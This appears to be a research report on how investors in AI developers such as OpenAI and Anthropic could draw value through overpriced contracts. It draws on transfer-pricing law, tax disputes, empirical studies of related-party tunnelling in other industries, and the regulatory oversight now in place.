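In the migraine drug example, the company forecasts profits of 1,400 over five years. If the subsidiary earns 1,450, the ratio is 104% and the royalty stands. If it earns 2,850, the ratio is 204%, and the IRS can raise the royalty for the year under examination. The ratio includes profits from all five years, but the IRS does not reopen the earlier years.

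Subramanian and Zollo (2024), in *The Commensurate With Income Standard in Transfer Pricing*, argue that the problem Congress wanted to solve was clearer than the standard it wrote. The main difficulty is that independent companies don't usually return money when a deal turns out better than expected. The regulations partly address this difficulty by blocking later adjustments where an unrelated buyer has licensed the same technology on substantially the same terms at an arm's-length price. They also make an exception for unforeseeable events, such as an earthquake that damages a factory. The OECD's approach to hard-to-value intangibles treats later profits as evidence about whether the original forecast was reasonable, and the company can try to rebut that evidence.

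AI licences could easily fall outside the 80–120% band. Anthropic's annualised revenue more than tripled in the first few months of 2026, so even an honest forecast from the year before could have been badly wrong. A large gap between forecast and actual profits would therefore be a good reason to examine an investor's original forecasts, but weak evidence by itself that a licence was underpriced. The evidence would be much stronger if the investor's board had expected profits several times higher than the forecast used to set the royalty.

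### Facebook, Microsoft and Coca-Cola

Facebook's dispute shows how much the inputs to a valuation matter. According to the U.S. Tax Court's *Facebook, Inc. & Subsidiaries v. Commissioner of Internal Revenue* (2025), the company agreed in September 2010 to share development costs with its Irish subsidiary, which also had to pay for the right to use Facebook's existing platform technology outside the US and Canada. The law firm Thompson Coburn (2025) says the licence also covered Facebook's user base and marketing assets. The subsidiary paid more than $14 billion in royalties and shared costs between 2010 and 2016, according to International Tax Review's *The IRS takes Facebook to court over its Irish tax structure*.

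The IRS challenged the valuation in 2016, and the Tax Court ruled in May 2025. Miller & Chevalier's *Tax Court Issues Split Ruling in Facebook* explains that the court approved the income method the IRS had used but rejected some of its key inputs. Weaver's *A Tale of Two Wins* reports that the valuation fell from $19.9 billion to $7.8 billion.

An income method converts forecast profits into a value today, so small changes to the assumptions add up:

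**Value today = future profit ÷ (1 + discount rate)ⁿ, for a profit n years away**

A profit of $1 billion ten years from now is worth about $386 million today at a 10% discount rate and $247 million at 15%. Two honest auditors using the same profit forecast could therefore differ by a third or more on the value of a model licence.

The first tax bill was $1.73 million, but Facebook had warned that it could owe as much as $9 billion if the IRS's position applied to later years (Bloomberg Government's *Facebook Mostly Loses on Intangibles Valuation in Tax Court*). The IRS has since used the later-profits rule to increase the company's income for 2017 to 2019. Meta, as Facebook is now called, argues that the court has already valued the same assets (Law360's *Meta Says IRS Seeks 'Do-Over' Of Facebook Case*). By September 2026, 16 years after the contract was signed, Meta was contesting a bill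 of nearly $16 billion and the regulations behind it, while the IRS maintained that an appeals court had already rejected Meta's arguments (Law360's *IRS Defends Regs In Meta's Fight Against $16B Tax Bill*).

Microsoft disclosed in October 2023 that the IRS wanted another $28.9 billion in tax for 2004 to 2013, plus penalties and interest. The dispute is mainly about how Microsoft divided profit among its companies in different countries. Microsoft disagreed and said it would appeal within the IRS, which it expected to take several years. No settlement or court ruling appears to have followed. The disputed years predate OpenAI, so the case doesn't involve Microsoft's contracts with it.

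Coca-Cola's case depended on which companies the IRS used as comparables. Coca-Cola's foreign subsidiaries make drink concentrate and sell it to bottlers. The IRS compared these subsidiaries with independent bottlers and judged that they kept too much profit, and the Tax Court agreed in 2020. Coca-Cola appealed. *Coca-Cola takes its fight with the IRS to federal appeals court* (Revell, 2026) puts the tax and interest at stake at about $20 billion, and *Coca-Cola's $20B tax fight reaches federal appeals court this week* (Randall, 2026) describes the dispute as a decade old.

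Coca-Cola had relied for decades on an agreement with the IRS about how to calculate these prices. Law360's *11th Circ. Judges Question Coke's View Of IRS As Arbitrary* reports that in June 2026 the appeals judges questioned both sides about whether the IRS had been arbitrary in abandoning it. No ruling appears to have followed. A regulator that approved a formula for pricing compute contracts would face the same question if it later abandoned the formula.

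### What tax guidance covers on AI

None of those disputes is about AI, and tax authorities have published little that directly concerns it. In June 2026, the OECD proposed new guidance on services that companies in the same group provide to each other, but it says the changes are not meant to alter the general principles (OECD, 2026). PwC's *Beyond cost-plus* (2026) reports that the draft includes an AI-driven healthcare service that also transfers intangible property. Whether a service transfers such property affects its price, because an auditor might value a routine service by its cost but would value technology by the profit it could earn.

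According to PwC, the OECD's draft guidance on intragroup services would end any presumption that services should be priced from their cost. The draft suggests a profit split for highly integrated or unique services, and it treats net margins as potentially unreliable when the provider owns valuable technology. An AI developer that served an owner's products could fit both descriptions. The OECD has not yet agreed the guidance and hopes to finish it by 2027, according to Bloomberg Tax's *OECD Aims to Finalize New Intragroup Services Guidance by 2027* (2026).

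Training data raises a similar problem. Pastore, Osborn and Giardelli (2026), in *AI Training Data and Transfer Pricing*, point out that companies must apply regulations that do not expressly mention AI. How the data is delivered may determine whether the deal counts as a licence of intangible property or as a service. The deal looks like a licence if a social network gives an affiliated developer a copy of its posts, and more like a service if the network keeps the posts and trains a model for the developer, although the developer may benefit about as much either way.

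The article cites Meta's $14.3 billion investment in the data company Scale AI as evidence that data is valuable. An auditor could not derive a price for data from that figure, because Meta bought shares as well as a closer relationship with a supplier.

### Do the rules cover an AI developer's investors?

Section 482 applies to companies under common control, but the US regulations set no minimum ownership percentage for control. Under them, "it is the reality of the control that is decisive", and several parties can have control by acting together towards a common goal. The regulations also presume control if companies have arbitrarily shifted income between them, so the IRS could infer control from an unusual price.

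Microsoft's 27% stake in OpenAI would probably not be enough to show control. OpenAI's nonprofit appoints the directors, and the two companies have bargained as separate businesses, with conflicting interests over the revenue share and cloud purchases. The case that Amazon controls Anthropic is even weaker, because Amazon's shares are nonvoting. The presumption of control might help the IRS against either investor, but only if the IRS first found evidence that the companies had shifted income arbitrarily. A large supplier driving a hard bargain would not count as arbitrary shifting.

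The rules fit Elon Musk's companies better. SpaceX and xAI had the same controlling owner before they merged, so the IRS could have tested the price of any deal between them. Tesla's case is less clear because Musk owns only about 20% of it, but the test is actual control, so his position as chief executive could also count.

Some countries use lower, more precise thresholds. German law generally treats two companies as related if one owns at least a quarter of the other or is entitled to at least a quarter of its profits, so Microsoft's stake in OpenAI would meet the test. Converting all its notes would give Amazon 23.6% of Anthropic, just below the threshold. India sets its main threshold at 26% of the votes, so nonvoting shares would not count, though its rules also cover some large lenders. These laws matter only for deals that affect tax in those countries, such as computing that a developer's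 German subsidiary buys from Microsoft.

Even where the rules apply, a tax authority may have no reason to use them. An overpriced compute contract moves profit from a developer to its supplier. If the developer is losing money, it pays no income tax either way, while a profitable US supplier pays 21% on the extra income. A $400 million overcharge would therefore raise US tax by about $84 million that year, though the developer could use its larger loss to reduce its tax later. If the IRS corrected the price, it would also have to lower the supplier's income and would lose that $84 million. A nonprofit parent or a minority shareholder would have a strong interest in the correction, but a tax audit does not protect them.

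US law prevents the IRS from publishing a company's tax return or audit findings. The public learned how Facebook valued its technology because Facebook took the IRS to court. When a company settles privately, outsiders might see only a change in the tax figure in its accounts.

### What transfer-pricing documents and country reports add

Companies in a multinational group normally prepare documents to support their prices. Under the OECD's system, a master file describes the whole group, and local files describe each country's main related-party deals, including the functional map, the chosen method and the comparables. A local file would be very useful to an auditor of a governance limit, but these files are usually confidential, and OpenAI and Microsoft don't have to write one for their cloud contract unless a tax law treats them as related.

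Groups with annual revenue of at least €750 million also give tax authorities a country-by-country report. It lists their revenue, profit, tax, staff and assets in each country. Tax authorities use it to choose what to audit, because a large profit in a country with few staff may mean that prices have moved profit there.

The European Union now requires large groups to publish a version of this report. According to Dent's *Microsoft filing shows how it shifts profits around* (2026), Microsoft's report shows how it declares profits in different European countries to reduce its tax bill. Microsoft reported $47 billion of profit and $5.6 billion of tax in Ireland, according to The Irish Times' *Microsoft’s Irish business paid $5.6bn in corporation tax last year* (2026). That is about $7 million of profit for each of its 6,654 Irish employees. In the year to June 2026, Microsoft paid $6.5 billion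 of tax in Ireland, more than the $6.25 billion it paid in US federal tax, according to The Irish Times' *Microsoft paid more tax to Ireland than Washington last year* (2026).

High profit per employee is a reason to ask questions, but it does not show that any price was wrong. Microsoft runs much of its international business through Ireland, and a company can earn a great deal from technology with few staff nearby. An auditor would still have to test the contracts that put the technology and the sales there.

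Australia has introduced public reports that give separate figures for Australia and about 40 other listed jurisdictions, and distinguish between revenue from related companies abroad and revenue from outside customers. The EU's reports give figures for each member state and for countries on the EU's tax blacklists, but can combine the rest of the world into one total, so a US developer's profits at home might not be shown separately.

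Neither version would list OpenAI's payments to Microsoft as related-party revenue, because the two companies belong to different groups. The effect of a single contract would also be hard to spot in the country totals. A $400 million overcharge recorded in Ireland would add less than 1% to the $50.5 billion of profit Microsoft made there in the year to June 2026.

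## How has leakage around a cap been measured in other industries?

A tax auditor can demand to see a contract and tests one at a time. Researchers who study nursing homes, health insurers and family business groups rarely see the contracts, so they compare large numbers of similar companies and look for differences that fair prices would not produce.

### Nursing homes that rent from their owners

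US nursing homes can benefit from reporting low profits. The public programmes Medicare and Medicaid pay for most nursing home care, and many states consider a home's reported costs when they set Medicaid rates. The industry also cites thin profits when it opposes rules that would require more staff. The average profit margin that homes reported to the federal government over about two decades was 0.13%.

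77% of nursing homes buy something from a related party, almost always a company with exactly the same owners. *Tunneling and Hidden Profits in Health Care* (Gandhi and Olenski, 2024) estimates how much profit leaves the homes through these purchases, using reports from Illinois, which has made homes itemise their payments to related parties since 2000. Rent and management fees made up more than three-quarters of the money.

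Homes that buy from sister companies report higher costs, but they also tend to be larger and are more often in Chicago, where property may cost more. Gandhi and Olenski therefore followed individual homes over time. They found 83 cases in which a home that owned its building began renting from a sister company, and 79 in which a home began paying a sister company for management. They tracked costs from four years before each switch to four years after it, and did the same for homes that had not switched:

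**Extra cost = (switching home's cost after − before) − (other homes' cost after − before)**

Suppose a home's property costs rise from $4,000 to $6,000 per bed when it starts renting from its owner's other company. Over the same years, other homes' costs rise from $4,000 to $4,300. The first home's costs would probably have risen by $300 anyway, so the switch added $1,700. Economists call this method difference-in-differences.

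In the Illinois data, renting from a sister company added $1,744 a bed each year, or 42%. The homes saved about $2,600 a bed on interest, depreciation and property tax, but paid the sister company about $4,300. Switching to a sister management company added $1,124 a bed, or about 25%, although the paper's conclusion gives $1,435 for the same estimate.

Owners also seem to have gained when the homes sold their buildings. The homes' assets fell by $60,621 a bed, but their debts fell by only $27,794. The most plausible explanation for the $32,827 difference is that the sister companies paid too little for the buildings. After adjusting for the rise in property prices since the homes bought the buildings, Gandhi and Olenski estimate the gain at $54,396 a bed. An auditor who checked only the rent would miss this gain.

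The paper estimated the whole industry's hidden profit by working out how much of each related-party payment was markup, which was about 36% for property and 42% for management. On that basis, the average Illinois nursing home reported $137,632 of profit in 2019 and hid another $290,766, so 68% of the industry's profit was hidden. The 2024 version of the paper had put the share at 63%.

The 68% estimate is uncertain. The property markup could plausibly be between 16% and 56%, and the management markup between 12% and 72%. If both were at the bottom of their ranges, the hidden share would be a little over 40% by a rough calculation. The estimate also assumes that the 62% of homes already buying from related parties in 2000 had markups similar to those of the homes that switched later, but theirs might have been higher or lower.

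The more basic objection is that the homes may have got something for the extra money, such as better management. Gandhi and Olenski can't rule this out, but costs jumped in the year of the switch, and they found no meaningful change in the number of beds, patients or nurses. Their measures of patients' health were too noisy to exclude a real improvement or decline.

Owners had another reason to separate the buildings from the nursing homes, because a patient who sues a home can collect less if it owns little. In national data, homes' malpractice spending fell by 32% after they began renting from a related party. Gandhi and Olenski think the practices they found are probably legal.

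Therapy payments to related parties showed no detectable markup, perhaps because regulators can check the amount of therapy against patients' records. Nobody can measure the amount of management this way. If AI contracts follow this pattern, an auditor should worry more about engineering support and access to research than about metered computing.

In Illinois, nursing homes and their sister companies report costs in the same categories, and the state sometimes audits the reports. No AI developer publishes its costs in this form.

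An auditor with access to the invoices could still try a before-and-after comparison. Seven of Anthropic's suppliers bought its shares in November 2026, so the auditor could check whether their prices to Anthropic then rose faster than their prices to other customers. Seven cases would give a much less reliable answer than 83. Some suppliers had also promised, when they signed their contracts, to buy shares, so their earlier prices may already include any favour.

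### Health insurers that own clinics

Since 2011, US health insurers have been under a rule that works much like a profit cap. They must spend at least 80% of premiums on medical care in plans for individuals and small groups, and 85% in plans for large groups. An insurer that spends less must refund the difference to its customers. Broadly:

**Medical loss ratio = spending on care ÷ premiums**

Profit and overheads have to come out of the remaining 15% or 20%. An insurer that also owns clinics can get around this by paying them more for the same care. Suppose an insurer collects $100 million in premiums for large groups, and the care its customers need costs $80 million at fair prices:

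| | Fair prices | Insurer pays its own clinics $5 million extra |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on care | $80 million | $85 million |
| Medical loss ratio | 80% | 85% |
| Refund to customers | $5 million | none |
| Left for the insurer | $15 million | $15 million |
| Extra profit at the clinics | none | $5 million |
| Total for the group | $15 million | $20 million |

Customers get the same care in both cases but lose their refund. If competition is weak, the group can also raise premiums. Every extra dollar it pays its own clinics lets it charge about $1.18 more in premiums without breaking the 85% rule.

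UnitedHealth Group owns both UnitedHealthcare, the largest US health insurer, and Optum, which provides health care and other services. Optum's care division, Optum Health, received $63.6 billion of its $100.5 billion revenue from related companies in 2025, according to Brookings' *Mapping vertical integration in US health insurance*. Brookings' *Related businesses and preservation of Medicare's Medical Loss Ratio rules* found that 17% of UnitedHealthcare's spending went to related businesses in 2019, more than double the share in 2016. These totals show how much spending could include overcharges, but not whether any of it did.

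Arnold and Fulton (2025), in *UnitedHealthcare Pays Optum Providers More Than Non-Optum Providers*, compared what UnitedHealthcare paid Optum's doctors with what it paid others. Optum's doctors might be better or work in more expensive areas, so Arnold and Fulton also looked at what rival insurers paid the same two groups.

UnitedHealthcare paid Optum practices 62% more than its rivals did, Healthcare Dive reports. But it also paid other practices 38% more than its rivals did, so most of the 62% reflects generally higher payments. The remainder is the extra that went to Optum:

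**Relative markup = 1.62 ÷ 1.38 − 1 = 17%**

In areas where UnitedHealthcare had at least a quarter of the insurance market, the gap was 61%. Arnold and Fulton expected a larger gap there because an insurer with strong competitors already has to spend most of its premiums on care, so it gains less by inflating that spending.

UnitedHealth told Healthcare Dive that it pays Optum in line with other providers, and that the study "cherry-picks data and is flat-out wrong". It argued that an insurer paying its own doctors 17% extra couldn't offer competitive plans. This argument is weakest where UnitedHealthcare has the largest market share, which is also where the study found the largest gap. The company also accused the study's funders, Arnold Ventures and the Commonwealth Fund, of bias.

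The company's criticism of the sample is stronger. The study covers 14 billing codes and more than 385,000 prices, but only 705 are prices that UnitedHealthcare paid Optum, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Study suggests UnitedHealthcare pays Optum docs more than other providers*. Arnold and Fulton acknowledged that their results might not apply to other services. Arnold added on Health Affairs' *A Health Podyssey* that the data showed prices at only one point in time. Arnold thought the spending rule was the most likely explanation, but a group might also overpay its own practices to pressure competing doctors.

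A later study found no sign of overpayment at surgery centres. Becker's ASC Review's *UnitedHealthcare paid its own ASCs $1,625 less than other payers for procedures* gives average fees from 2023 for two procedures, arthroscopy (keyhole surgery on a joint) and colonoscopy:

| Procedure and centre | UnitedHealthcare paid | Rival insurers paid | UnitedHealthcare's price as a share of rivals' |
|---|---|---|---|
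| Arthroscopy, centres it owns | $4,401 | $5,840 | 75% |
| Arthroscopy, other centres | $5,463 | $7,149 | 76% |
| Colonoscopy, centres it owns | $1,690 | $3,315 | 51% |
| Colonoscopy, other centres | $2,618 | $3,502 | 75% |

Arnold and Fulton calculate a relative markup of about −1% for arthroscopy and −32% for colonoscopy. UnitedHealthcare therefore seems to have paid its own surgery centres no more than it paid others, which would make the spending rule harder to meet. The two studies cover different services and years, so both could be right. They suggest that an auditor can't assume an owner inflates every price just because it has a reason to.

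Results are similarly mixed for hospitals that own insurance plans. In *Most hospitals with vertically integrated MA plans charge similar prices*, Mackleby and colleagues (2026) compared what each hospital charged its own private Medicare plan with what it charged other insurers' plans. The hospital's own plan paid 5.3% more on average, but most hospitals charged both about the same.

The measured case closest to an AI profit cap is Medicare's prescription drug programme, which extended the 85% rule to its insurers in 2014. *Profit Regulation and Strategic Transfer Pricing by Vertically Integrated Firms* (Kakani, Yde and colleagues, 2026) found that insurers then raised prices at their own pharmacies by 9.5%. Insurers most at risk of exceeding the allowed profit raised prices more, and the federal government bore more than a fifth of the cost. Something else might have raised pharmacy prices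 at the same time, but it would also have had to affect the insurers nearest the limit most.

The insurers' behaviour fits the earlier GPU example, in which an investor gains more from overcharging a developer once the investor has reached its cap. OpenAI's October 2025 recapitalisation also reduced what Microsoft would lose by overcharging OpenAI. An auditor with the Azure invoices could check whether prices rose after that date, although a single contract's prices could have risen for many other reasons.

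Arnold and Fulton could do their study because federal rules now make insurers publish the price they have negotiated with each provider. Before that, researchers could see only averages across insurers. Cloud companies publish list prices, but large customers negotiate their own prices, which nobody has to publish.

An outsider who had the negotiated prices could test a compute contract in the same way. Suppose a developer pays $2.40 per GPU-hour to a cloud company that owns some of its shares, and $2.20 to an independent one. If other customers pay both clouds $2.00, the relative markup is about 9%. The developer's unusual size would distort the result only if the two clouds treated large customers differently.

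### Family business groups in India

In many countries, one family controls several companies but owns much more of some than of others. The family gains by moving profit from a company in which it owns 10% to one in which it owns 50%, at the expense of the first company's other shareholders.

Bertrand, Mehta and Mullainathan, in *Ferreting Out Tunneling* (2002), devised a test for this that doesn't require examining contracts. It compares the change in a company's profit with the change its industry's results predict. If the steel industry's return on assets rises by one percentage point, a steel company with 10 billion rupees of assets should earn about 100 million more. If the controlling family is taking some of the money, the company will report a smaller rise, and some of the missing profit should turn up in companies the family owns more of. Little should flow the other way, because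 the family has no reason to move profit to a company it owns less of.

They applied the test to Indian companies between 1989 and 1999, using about 18,600 yearly observations. When an industry's good year should have added one rupee to a company's profit, independent companies earned about 1.05 rupees more and companies in family groups earned about 0.75 more, a shortfall of about 30%. The shortfall was largest in companies whose directors owned the fewest shares.

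Part of the missing money reappeared in other group companies. For each rupee that the rest of the group should have earned, the average group company gained about 0.011 rupees. The average group had about 15 companies, so these gains add up to around 61% of the shortfall. The rest may have been wasted or gone to private companies outside the data.

Bertrand and colleagues found that the money came mainly from companies in which the directors owned little. If group companies were instead insuring one another, with those having a good year helping those having a bad one, money would flow in both directions. The evidence on where the money went is weaker. The companies with the highest director ownership seemed to receive more than the others, but the difference was not statistically significant.

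Group companies' operating profits responded normally to a good year. The shortfall appeared in other items, such as interest, bad debts and one-off charges, so the money did not seem to move through the prices of ordinary goods and services. An audit of those prices would have missed most of it. The equivalents for an AI developer would be loans, notes and share issues, such as the 9% notes that Anthropic can issue to Broadcom.

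Siegel and Choudhury (2010), in *A Reexamination of Tunneling and Business Groups*, disputed the finding. They argued that group companies pursue different strategies from independent companies in the same industry, including investing more in research and development. A company that makes different products from its competitors may gain less when the industry has a good year, even if nobody is taking its money. After accounting for strategy, they found that Indian groups were not tunnelling on average.

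The same dispute would arise over any comparison between AI developers, which differ greatly in their products and spending. There are also far too few of them to calculate a reliable industry average.

A developer's good year should also raise its investors' profits for legitimate reasons. When Anthropic sells more, it buys more computing from Amazon, so Amazon's profit would rise even at fair prices. The test fits Elon Musk's companies better because he controls them both and his share of SpaceX is about twice his share of Tesla. Under the test, profit would be expected to move from Tesla to SpaceX, but two companies are too few to check this statistically.

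### Utilities and their affiliates

Most customers of a local gas or electricity utility can't switch to another, so regulators set its prices to cover its costs and a reasonable return. If the utility's parent company also owns one of its suppliers, the group can profit by having the utility overpay that supplier and pass the cost on to customers.

US regulators try to prevent this with rules on affiliate prices. Under a 2008 Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) rule, a utility with captive customers may not pay an affiliate more than the market price for goods and services other than power. When it sells these to an affiliate, it must charge its cost or the market price, whichever is higher. Some states are stricter about purchases and allow the utility to pay only the lower of cost or market price.

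In the GPU example, where the supplier's cost is $1.60 an hour and the market price is $2.00, the federal version would let a developer pay its investor up to $2.00, while the stricter version would set the limit at $1.60. An auditor could check the stricter limit from the supplier's books without finding a comparable transaction, but few investors would build data centres for a developer if they could earn nothing from them.

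Price rules can work and still leave firms another way to profit. *Can Vertically Integrated Firms Evade Pricing Regulation?* (Safavi, 2025) studied 403 contracts that reserved space on new US gas pipelines between 2010 and 2021. Some buyers were utilities, some belonged to the same corporate group as the pipeline company, and some were both. Only buyers that were both had a reason to overpay, because only they could both pass the cost to captive customers and keep the profit in the group.

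These buyers did not pay higher markups than others, but they bought too much capacity. After a pipeline expanded, capacity use at their locations fell by 51–70% relative to other buyers' locations. Safavi estimates that they had reserved about 30 percentage points more capacity than they needed. Buyers pay a fixed monthly fee for reserved capacity whether or not they use it, so the excess became revenue for the pipeline company. By a rough extrapolation to all interstate projects, customers overpaid by $2.4 billion.

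Safavi found that utilities underused their affiliated capacity even on very cold days, for which they might reasonably reserve spare capacity. Capacity use rose when pipeline companies were affiliated with unregulated buyers, so common ownership alone does not explain the waste.

Safavi suggests that regulators controlled the price better than the quantity because they could check construction costs when the companies signed the contract, but couldn't know for years how much gas customers would need. In 2018, FERC approved a $287 million pipeline based on a contract with an affiliated utility, although demand for gas in the region was flat.

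Anthropic's minimum-spend commitments could benefit its suppliers in the same way, but Anthropic has more reason than a utility to resist waste, because it can't count on captive customers to pay for it.

Safavi could find the prices because FERC's disclosure rules make many pipeline contracts public in full, and could measure the waste from daily records of gas flows. No AI developer publishes equivalent prices or usage records.

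### Community interest companies

The community interest company (CIC) is a British type of company with a built-in governance limit. It must benefit a community, and Parliament created the form in 2004 for people who wanted to run a social enterprise without becoming a charity. A CIC with shareholders can generally pay private investors no more than 35% of its distributable profits as dividends.

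A second limit caps interest on loans that depends on the company's performance at 20% a year of the amount owed, which stops an investor from taking unlimited profit as interest instead of dividends. Until 2014 the dividend per share was also capped, but the government removed that cap because it was discouraging investors. OpenAI similarly ended its profit cap because it needed to raise more money.

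The asset lock is the CIC rule most relevant to indirect benefits. A CIC may not give away its assets or sell them for less than their full value, unless they go to a charity, another CIC or a similar body, or benefit the community. This rule covers payments as well as property. If a CIC pays an owner £300,000 for services worth £200,000, the dividend cap doesn't cover the extra £100,000, but the asset lock does. If the company closes, any money left after it has repaid its debts and its shareholders' original investment must go to another body with an asset lock.

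Each CIC files a public annual report covering its dividends, its directors' pay and any assets it transferred for less than full value. The CIC regulator can investigate a company, order an audit, and appoint or remove directors. But the regulator describes its approach as light-touch, and the report depends on the company's own view of what its contracts are worth. A company that overpaid an owner but thought the price was fair would report no transfer. The regulator would need an arm's-length price to show that the owner was overpaid.

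OpenAI's for-profit company and Anthropic are Delaware public benefit corporations, a form with no dividend cap or asset lock. Delaware requires them to report on their public purpose only every two years, and only to their shareholders. The report doesn't have to mention contracts with investors.

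## What can regulators see today?

Unlike nursing homes and gas pipeline companies, AI developers do not have to report their costs or prices, but several US authorities can demand their contracts. Three of them have already looked at deals between developers and their investors. The attorneys general of California and Delaware reviewed OpenAI's 2025 recapitalisation, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) studied cloud companies' investments in OpenAI and Anthropic.

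### What OpenAI must tell California

California's attorney general supervises charities that hold assets in the state, so OpenAI needed to satisfy that office before it recapitalised. The investigation took about a year and a half, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025). It ended in the October 2025 memorandum, which gives the office several continuing rights to information:

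| What OpenAI must provide | When | Would it reveal an overpriced contract? |
|---|---|---|
| Meetings with members of a nonprofit board committee | Twice a year | Only if the office asks |
| Meetings with the company's senior staff | Every quarter, or more often if needed | Only if the office asks |
| Notice of four kinds of change, with all material facts | 21 days before the nonprofit consents | Only if the contract is relevant to the change |
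| The contract giving the nonprofit's safety committee its powers, and any material amendments | Promptly | No |
| A public report on progress towards the mission | At least once a year | Only if OpenAI includes it |

The four changes are a change of control of the for-profit company, a change to its mission, a charter amendment that weakens the nonprofit's special shares, and a move of either headquarters out of California. The office has its strongest rights during reviews of these changes. It can demand any further information that is material, the nonprofit must pay for the office's outside experts, and an incomplete notice does not count as filed. If a cloud company tried to take control of OpenAI, the attorney general could therefore ask for its computing contracts.

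The memorandum does not require OpenAI to notify the attorney general before signing a contract with an investor or insider, even one as large as its $250 billion Azure commitment. *OpenAI Report Card*, a campaigners' review published a year after the restructuring, cites a $20 billion contract that OpenAI signed with the chip company Cerebras about two months after the memorandum. Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and the OpenAI director Adam D'Angelo all held shares in Cerebras. The review calls the contract part of a pattern of self-dealing, but the shareholdings alone do not show that OpenAI paid too much.

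The attorney general could have raised the Cerebras contract at a quarterly meeting. OpenAI must help set the agenda and provide timely information about its operations, which seem to include its largest purchases. But the office would have to know what to ask about, and the memorandum does not specify how detailed the answers must be.

OpenAI also promised "robust" conflict-of-interest policies and an audit committee of only independent directors. It doesn't have to give the attorney general the policies, a list of directors' outside investments or a record of who withdrew from which decision. OpenAI's board decides whether a director's outside ties compromise their independence.

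The memorandum sets firmer terms for the free services that the for-profit company must provide to the nonprofit. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the nonprofit's board decides. The company cannot end the arrangement without the nonprofit's written consent.

The California Attorney General agreed not to object on the condition that OpenAI had left out no material facts. The office said it relied solely on what OpenAI provided, including OpenAI's assurance that the terms were financially fair to the nonprofit. If OpenAI had hidden an important contract with an insider, the office could argue that its agreement no longer held. That gave OpenAI a good reason to disclose fully in October 2025, but it does little to reveal contracts signed since.

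The attorney general kept all its other legal powers, so it can still investigate whether the nonprofit's directors are protecting charitable assets. Those powers apply most directly to the nonprofit, but the for-profit company signs the supply contracts. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), from a coalition that had opposed OpenAI's original plan, concluded that the attorneys general now had a narrower role because the nonprofit had less control over the business. It added that regular meetings and reports might still increase oversight in practice.

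### Delaware's conditions

OpenAI's nonprofit is a Delaware corporation, and under Delaware law the attorney general represents a charity's beneficiaries. The Delaware Department of Justice described OpenAI's beneficiaries as "all of humanity". The attorney general's office hired its own lawyers and a financial adviser, the investment bank Moelis, to analyse the recapitalisation.

Delaware's conditions closely match California's. Both states get regular meetings, a public annual report and notice of changes to control, mission or the nonprofit's special shares. Only California gets notice if a headquarters leaves the state. Neither state's conditions cover contracts with investors or insiders.

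The two offices may know much more than the public about what the nonprofit gave up. Not For Private Gain pointed out in 2025 that OpenAI had not disclosed the details of its profit caps, some of which later came out in the Musk trial. OpenAI had also not said how many shares the nonprofit would get from a warrant that pays out if OpenAI's share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years. Without that number, outsiders cannot fully value what the nonprofit received.

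### The first year under the agreements

In September 2026, Not For Private Gain (2026) assessed OpenAI's compliance with each condition. It rated OpenAI "presumed compliant" on many of them because it found no sign of a breach but also little public evidence. For example, it found nothing about how often OpenAI had met the attorneys general or what they had discussed.

The coalition was most concerned about the nonprofit's independence. At the time, every nonprofit director except one also sat on the for-profit company's board. The nonprofit had hired people to make grants, but there was no public evidence of staff dedicated to overseeing the company. A director who wanted to check the price of a computing contract would probably have to rely on the company's own employees or hire an outside expert.

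OpenAI has since met one of the conditions the assessment listed as outstanding. On September 9, it appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, to serve only on the nonprofit's board. Two of the nonprofit's 11 directors now serve only the nonprofit, the minimum the agreements require.

Two other directors, David Vélez and Robin Vince, joined both boards in July. Each runs a financial company that is a large enough customer for OpenAI to profile on its website. Their conflict is the reverse of the one involving Cerebras, because a customer gains when OpenAI charges too little. OpenAI's chairman, Bret Taylor, has a similar tie as chief executive of Sierra, an AI company that *OpenAI Report Card* describes as an OpenAI "Frontier Partner".

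Not For Private Gain rated OpenAI "potentially noncompliant" with its promise of a majority-independent board, because most directors had business ties to OpenAI or interests in the sector. It accepted that OpenAI would pass a narrower test, since Altman is the only director who works for the company. It also found no public confirmation that the promised audit committee, the natural body to review an insider's contract, exists or of who sits on it.

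OpenAI argues that the structure protects the mission. In a letter to California's attorney general, OpenAI (2025) wrote that the nonprofit would stay in control and that its large shareholding would give it money and technology for its work. Zico Kolter, who chairs the nonprofit's safety committee, testified in the Musk trial that the committee had formally requested delays to two model releases and met no resistance. His testimony is good evidence that the nonprofit can overrule the company on safety, but the committee's powers cover safety and security, not prices. OpenAI does not appear to have replied publicly to the September assessment.

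OpenAI also does not appear to have published its first annual mission report by early December, more than 13 months after the recapitalisation. The memorandum gives no exact due date, so OpenAI could say that a report covering the first full year is not yet late. The report may contain little about suppliers. Even Not For Private Gain's list of eight topics for the report includes directors' independence and divided loyalties but not contracts with investors.

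The assessment also describes a way for value to leave the nonprofit without any supplier. In June the OpenAI Foundation became a founding partner of RAISE US, a charity that helps workers adapt to AI. Other founding partners, including Microsoft and Anthropic, appear to have contributed from their for-profit businesses. Suppose OpenAI's for-profit company would otherwise have given $10 million. The Foundation, which owns about 26% of the company, would have borne $2.6 million. If the Foundation pays instead, it bears all $10 million, and the other shareholders save $7.4 million. The Foundation's tax return should show the grant, but not whether the company would otherwise have made it.

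The same problem could arise on a much larger scale. OpenAI has proposed that several AI companies each give the US government a 5% stake, but has not said whose shares it would use. The Foundation's stake would fall from 26% to about 24.7% if OpenAI issued new shares, or to 21% if the Foundation gave up its own. At OpenAI's $852 billion valuation during the trial, the difference would be worth about $32 billion. The memorandum's four notice events do not clearly cover a gift of the Foundation's shares, though the attorneys general could challenge one under charity law.

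### What the FTC saw in the cloud deals

The FTC has probably seen more of these contracts than any other US agency. Section 6(b) of the FTC Act lets it order companies to answer questions about their business and their relations with other companies, even if it suspects no violation. In January 2024 it ordered Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, OpenAI and Anthropic to supply their partnership agreements, documents explaining the reasons for the deals, and information they had given to other governments. The answers ran until September 2024.

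The FTC's *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025) confirms several routes by which value can reach an investor. Multiple partnerships included revenue sharing, and developers had to spend a large part of the money they received on their investor's cloud. At least one cloud company said publicly that its investment and the spending commitment were separate, but internal documents suggested that several of the companies saw them as linked. This evidence supports testing the share price and the computing price together.

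One cloud company also wrote that it had little to lose from building for its partner, because it could resell the machines or use them itself. That makes it more plausible that a minimum-spend commitment would let a supplier get paid twice for capacity its partner leaves unused.

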